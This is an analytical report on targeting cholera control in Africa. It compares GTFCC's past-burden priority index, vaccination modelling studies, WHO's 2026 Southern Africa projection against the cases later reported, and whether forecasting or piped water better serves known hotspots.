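GTFCC's *Identification of Priority Areas for Multisectoral Interventions (PAMIs) for cholera control* (2023) sets out a points system for countries with moderate or high transmission, which a ministry can run in a spreadsheet. Each district, or other unit the country uses to allocate resources, gets up to three points on each of four indicators.

| Indicator | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
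|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence (cases per 100,000 people a year) | No cases | Below the median | Median to 80th percentile | 80th percentile or above |
| Mortality (deaths per 100,000 people a year) | No deaths | Below the median | Median to 80th percentile | 80th percentile or above |
| Persistence (share of weeks with a suspected case) | No cases | Below the median | Median to 80th percentile | 80th percentile or above |
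| Test positivity (share of tested patients with cholera) | 0% | Up to 10% | Over 10%, up to 30% | Over 30% |

The medians and percentiles come only from districts that had cases or, for mortality, deaths. For example, a district scores 9 out of 12 (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) if it is in the top fifth for incidence, is between the median and the 80th percentile for mortality and persistence, and has a positivity of 12 per cent. Officials and experts then agree at a workshop on the minimum score for a priority area, which was 9 in Cameroon.

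Positivity counts in full only if at least 80 per cent of districts tested someone in at least half of the weeks when they had suspected cases. With less testing, the ministry either counts the years with a positive test instead, for at most two points, or drops the indicator. (Sudan's index used only the other three indicators.) Without this rule, a district with a good laboratory could outrank one that has more cholera but no laboratory. GTFCC also tells ministries to ask which blank entries mean no cases and which mean no report, whereas the Congolese panel treated both as zero.

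A district barely in the top fifth for incidence gets the same three points as one with 20 times its incidence. Incidence, mortality and persistence are probably correlated, so the index may largely count the same past burden three times.

The index uses no forecasts or weather data. Climate appears only in an optional list of 12 vulnerability factors, one of which is a high risk of heavy rain, floods or drought. Three others cover unsafe water, poor sanitation and a lack of handwashing facilities. Planners mark each factor as present or absent. They can use the list to add districts whose index is unreliable, for example because reports are missing or a recent vaccination campaign reduced cases.

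These additions make up 27 per cent of the final list in both Cameroon and Kenya. Of Cameroon's 48 priority districts, 35 qualified through the index and 13 because they had at least nine of the 12 vulnerability factors. *Mapping of cholera Priority Areas for Multisectoral Interventions (PAMIs)*, by Kiama, Okunga and colleagues, reports 78 Kenyan sub-counties chosen by the index and 29 added for vulnerability.

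Cameroon's priority districts hold 40 per cent of the population and had 91 per cent of the cholera cases from 2016 to 2023. Planners used those same cases to choose most of the districts, so the 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to the districts' share of future cases.

Countries with few recent outbreaks have too little data to rank districts this way. GTFCC's *Identification of Priority Areas for Multisectoral Interventions (PAMIs) for cholera elimination* (2023) tells them to choose places that reported recent outbreaks or that score above a threshold on a vulnerability index. Sikder and colleagues' random forest might be most useful here, since there is little past incidence to use instead. Under both methods, a country normally redraws its list only every five years or so, so a forecast for the coming season cannot change it.

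### Targeting past burden when hotspots move

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, starting vaccination in the districts with the highest past incidence averted three times as many cases as starting in those with the worst access to water. The order also had a large effect on the cost per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

| Districts vaccinated first | Cost per DALY averted |
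|---|---|
| Highest past incidence | $1,843 |
| High-incidence districts, one group of countries at a time | $2,383 |
| Worst access to improved water | $5,394 |
| Worst access to improved sanitation | $16,546 |
| No targeting | $21,213 |

The abstract gives the cost of the second strategy, the easiest to organise, as $1,843. The detailed results are more plausible because the first strategy averted more cases.

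Lee and colleagues call the first strategy a best case because their simulation keeps cholera rates constant. They also warn against using their results to identify places at risk of newly introduced cholera.

Perez-Saez and colleagues mapped cholera's shift from western to eastern Africa and tested their maps against the places that reported cholera in 2022 and 2023. A programme for 100 million people would have reached 19 per cent of the population of those places if planners had targeted it using incidence from 2016–2020, but only 13 per cent using incidence from 2011–2015. Newer records thus increased the share reached by almost half, without any forecasting model. Using all ten years worked about as well as using only the last five.

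The team still recommends targeting by past burden, but more cautiously. They advise countries to check whether their priority list changes when they use a different period, and to consider changes in risk factors. In their view, the best targets are districts that had at least 100 cases per 100,000 people a year over the last five years, or at least 10 over ten years.

Better testing may also make targeting more efficient. *Enhanced cholera surveillance to improve vaccination campaign efficiency*, a modelling study of 35 African countries, compares targeting vaccination by confirmed and by suspected cholera cases. Targeting by confirmed cases averted 10.8 cases per 1,000 people vaccinated, compared with 6.9 for suspected cases, but slightly fewer cases in total. Testing added $31 per case averted, while vaccination costs fell by $248 per case averted.

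### The same doses by past incidence or predicted risk

Suppose a programme has 136 million doses for a five-year period, enough to give two doses to 68 per cent of people in districts with 100 million inhabitants. That is about 27 million doses a year, compared with the world production capacity of 37 to 50 million in 2024 that Perez-Saez and colleagues cite. The following calculation combines their results with Lee and colleagues' figures for the vaccine, and assumes that:

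- Africa has 125,718 reported cases a year, as in 2016–2020
- everyone gets the vaccine just before the five years begin
- protection falls from 60 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in the fifth, an average of 41 per cent
- vaccination does not protect anyone else, and nobody moves away.

Vaccination then averts about 28 per cent of the cases in the chosen districts (0.68 × 0.41).

| How planners choose the districts | Share of all cases in those districts | Cases averted in five years |
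|---|---|---|
| Past incidence | 37% | 65,500 |
| Predicted risk, closing a quarter of the gap to perfect knowledge | 44% | 78,300 |
| Predicted risk, closing half the gap | 52% | 91,100 |
| Perfect knowledge | 66% | 116,800 |

With the same doses, choosing districts with a forecast that closed half the gap would avert about 25,700 more cases than choosing them by past incidence. But if the forecast chose districts with only 25 per cent of the cases, vaccination would avert about 21,200 fewer. The two middle rows are hypothetical, because none of the teams discussed earlier tested a forecast of district incidence over five years. Google's forecasts extend only eight weeks ahead, so they would suit emergency vaccination better.

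A forecast is less useful for a programme that covers only 50 million people, because past incidence identifies the very worst-affected districts almost as well as perfect knowledge would.

### WHO's projection for Southern Africa

In *Southern Africa faces acute surge in cholera due to floods, displacement* (2026), WHO's regional office for Africa reported 4,320 cases in Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, Zambia and Zimbabwe from 1 January to 15 February, more than seven times the figure for the same weeks of 2025. It projected 12,000 to 22,000 more cases in Southern Africa from March to August "under the most probable scenarios". It did not publish a method with the projection, describe the scenarios or say how likely the true figure was to fall within the range.

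A simple calculation gives a similar answer. The five countries had been reporting about 94 cases a day, which comes to 17,280 over the 184 days from March to August, near the middle of the range. WHO may have used a much more sophisticated method, but outsiders can't tell whether it improved on this calculation.

The country tables that WHO published for March and for June show how many cases followed.

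| Country | Cases reported from 2 March to 28 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mozambique | 2,348 |
| Malawi | 2,184 |
| Zambia | 536 |
| Namibia | 57 |
| Zimbabwe | 12 |
| Total for the five countries | 5,137 |
| Angola | 4,989 |

To reach even 12,000 cases, the five countries would have needed almost 6,900 more in July and August. Malawi and Mozambique together reported only 192 in June, and WHO had no June figures for the other three. The projection was therefore almost certainly too high for these five countries. If WHO meant to include Angola, the total by late June was 10,126, much closer to the range. But the release does not list Angola among the affected countries, and most of Angola's cases came after early March.

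Late reports could raise the totals, and the response may have prevented some cases. The time of year probably explains more of the error, because most of the projected period fell after southern Africa's usual cholera season.

Flood damage alone would also have been a poor guide to where Mozambique needed cholera supplies in March. WHO lists Gaza, Inhambane, Maputo Province and Maputo City as the areas most affected by the rain, floods and cyclone since December. But 91 per cent of the country's cholera cases in March were in Nampula, Tete and Sofala, although heavy rain did reach nearly all provinces that month, including Tete.

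### The El Niño warning of November 2026

Agencies had several months' notice that El Niño could worsen cholera. In September, Arete News' *WHO maps 'very high' health risks as El Niño rapidly strengthens* (2026) reported that WHO's global assessment had listed cholera among the dangers. WHO repeated the warning on 10 November. WHO's *El Niño* describes the 2026–27 event as the strongest on record.

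By early December, weekly cases of acute watery diarrhoea and suspected cholera in Somalia had risen by more than 60 per cent in three weeks to 2,514, the highest weekly figure of the year. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) also reports nine deaths in a single week in Baidoa, where floods displaced thousands of families in 2026. The rise fits the pattern of more cholera in East Africa during El Niño, though conflict, hunger and a shrinking health system also made Somalia vulnerable.

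There is no clear public record of agencies moving vaccine, supplies or money because of the November warning. Most existing schemes cannot respond to such a warning. The emergency stockpile can be used only once there is an outbreak, the Congolese fund almost always pays out only after cases rise, and GTFCC's index is based on past years. A warning for a whole region is also little help in choosing districts. UNICEF asked for another 15 million dollars in August, according to Global Issues, but this was for outbreaks already under way in West and Central Africa.

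### A calendar for vaccination

The online map of cholera seasons by Zaitchik and colleagues gives more local guidance on timing. A ministry can look up the months when cholera is usually most common in an area and vaccinate shortly before them. There seems to be no published account of a ministry changing a campaign's date because of the map. GTFCC's method for choosing priority areas does not consider the season, since it selects places for a multi-year plan.

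The benefit of timing vaccination to the cholera season depends on how seasonal cholera is in the area. Where the three peak months account for 30 to 50 per cent of the year's risk, as they do for most people, well-timed vaccination would cover 1.2 to 2 times as many cases in its first three months of protection as vaccination at a random time. Timing matters most for single doses, because their protection fades sooner. But a ministry that receives vaccine just after the peak would have to leave people unprotected for most of a year to wait for the next one. If the area's season is weak, the ministry would probably do better to vaccinate at once.

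### Too little money, vaccine and staff

Many countries could not act on even a perfect forecast because they cannot pay for their existing cholera plans. *Africa's cholera resurgence exposes funding failures* (2025) reports that only 16 per cent of African countries fully fund these plans, but this may be a misreading of the original study. Medical Brief's *Long-term strategy vital to combat cholera threat in Africa* (2025) describes what is probably the same study, which covered 27 countries, and no whole number of countries out of 27 rounds to 16 per cent. The figure could instead be the average share of a plan's cost that a country had funded, or come from a smaller group of countries. Only Ethiopia, Kenya and Zambia were on track to eliminate cholera by 2030.

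Vaccine is scarce even for the places with the most cholera. Perez-Saez and colleagues estimate that 82 million people lived in areas with at least 100 cases per 100,000 people a year in 2016–2020. Giving each of them two doses every three years would take about 55 million doses a year, more than the world could produce in 2024. Production has since increased, but the emergency stock could still run out quickly if a ministry used it to act on forecasts. If health zones have about 200,000 people each, giving one dose to everyone in five new zones each week would take about a million doses a week. A stock of 2.6 million would run out in less than three weeks.

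Other epidemics need the same staff and money. *Cholera outbreaks hit six African countries as DRC battles record Ebola* (Aris, 2026) describes the Congolese Ebola outbreak as the country's largest on record. WHO lists five provinces with Ebola, including Nord-Kivu and Sud-Kivu, which had half of the country's cholera cases in June 2026. It says Ebola has added to existing problems with health care and sanitation there, but gives no number for cholera staff who moved to Ebola work. Staff shortages could also make forecasts less accurate, because clinics busy with Ebola may report fewer of their cholera cases.

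### Pipes or predictions

These shortages support the argument that known hotspots need piped water more than they need predictions. About 105 million people live in districts where cholera incidence was high in both 2011–2015 and 2016–2020. A ministry can find these districts without a model, and yearly warnings would not make their water safer. Clean water would also prevent other diarrhoeal diseases. Lee and colleagues concluded that even well-targeted vaccination would not reduce cholera enough to meet the global 2030 goal without large investments in water and sanitation.

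Nigeria's 2026 epidemic partly supports this view. More than 95 per cent of the country's cases by the end of June were in Borno, which had enough confirmed cases in 2018 and 2019 for Charnley and colleagues to include it in their model. Planners could have known from the old records that Borno was at risk, but not that Nigeria would report nearly 20,000 cases in June.

Supporters of forecasting can reply that cholera also affects many people outside the known hotspots. Another 313 million people live in districts where incidence was high in just one of the two periods, three times as many as in the districts where it stayed high. Building pipes and sewers for all of them would take many years, and some outbreaks begin in places that did not exist when the water projects were planned. In South Sudan, for example, WHO reported 2,100 cases in June 2026 in Rubkona, a county that hosts the country's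 largest camps for displaced people.

Forecasts can also be cheap to use. In an analysis that allAfrica (2026) republished in November, Miner, Ejiogu and Clark argue for including health risks in the weather warnings that communities already receive. This would hardly compete with water projects for money, but a large forecasting programme might, especially if it also took up the time of the few people who run surveillance.

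The case for forecasting is strongest in districts where cholera comes and goes, but there is less evidence that it works there than in districts where cholera is endemic. In the Congolese test, Google's data improved predictions most clearly in endemic zones, which a ministry could have chosen for new water pipes without a forecast.
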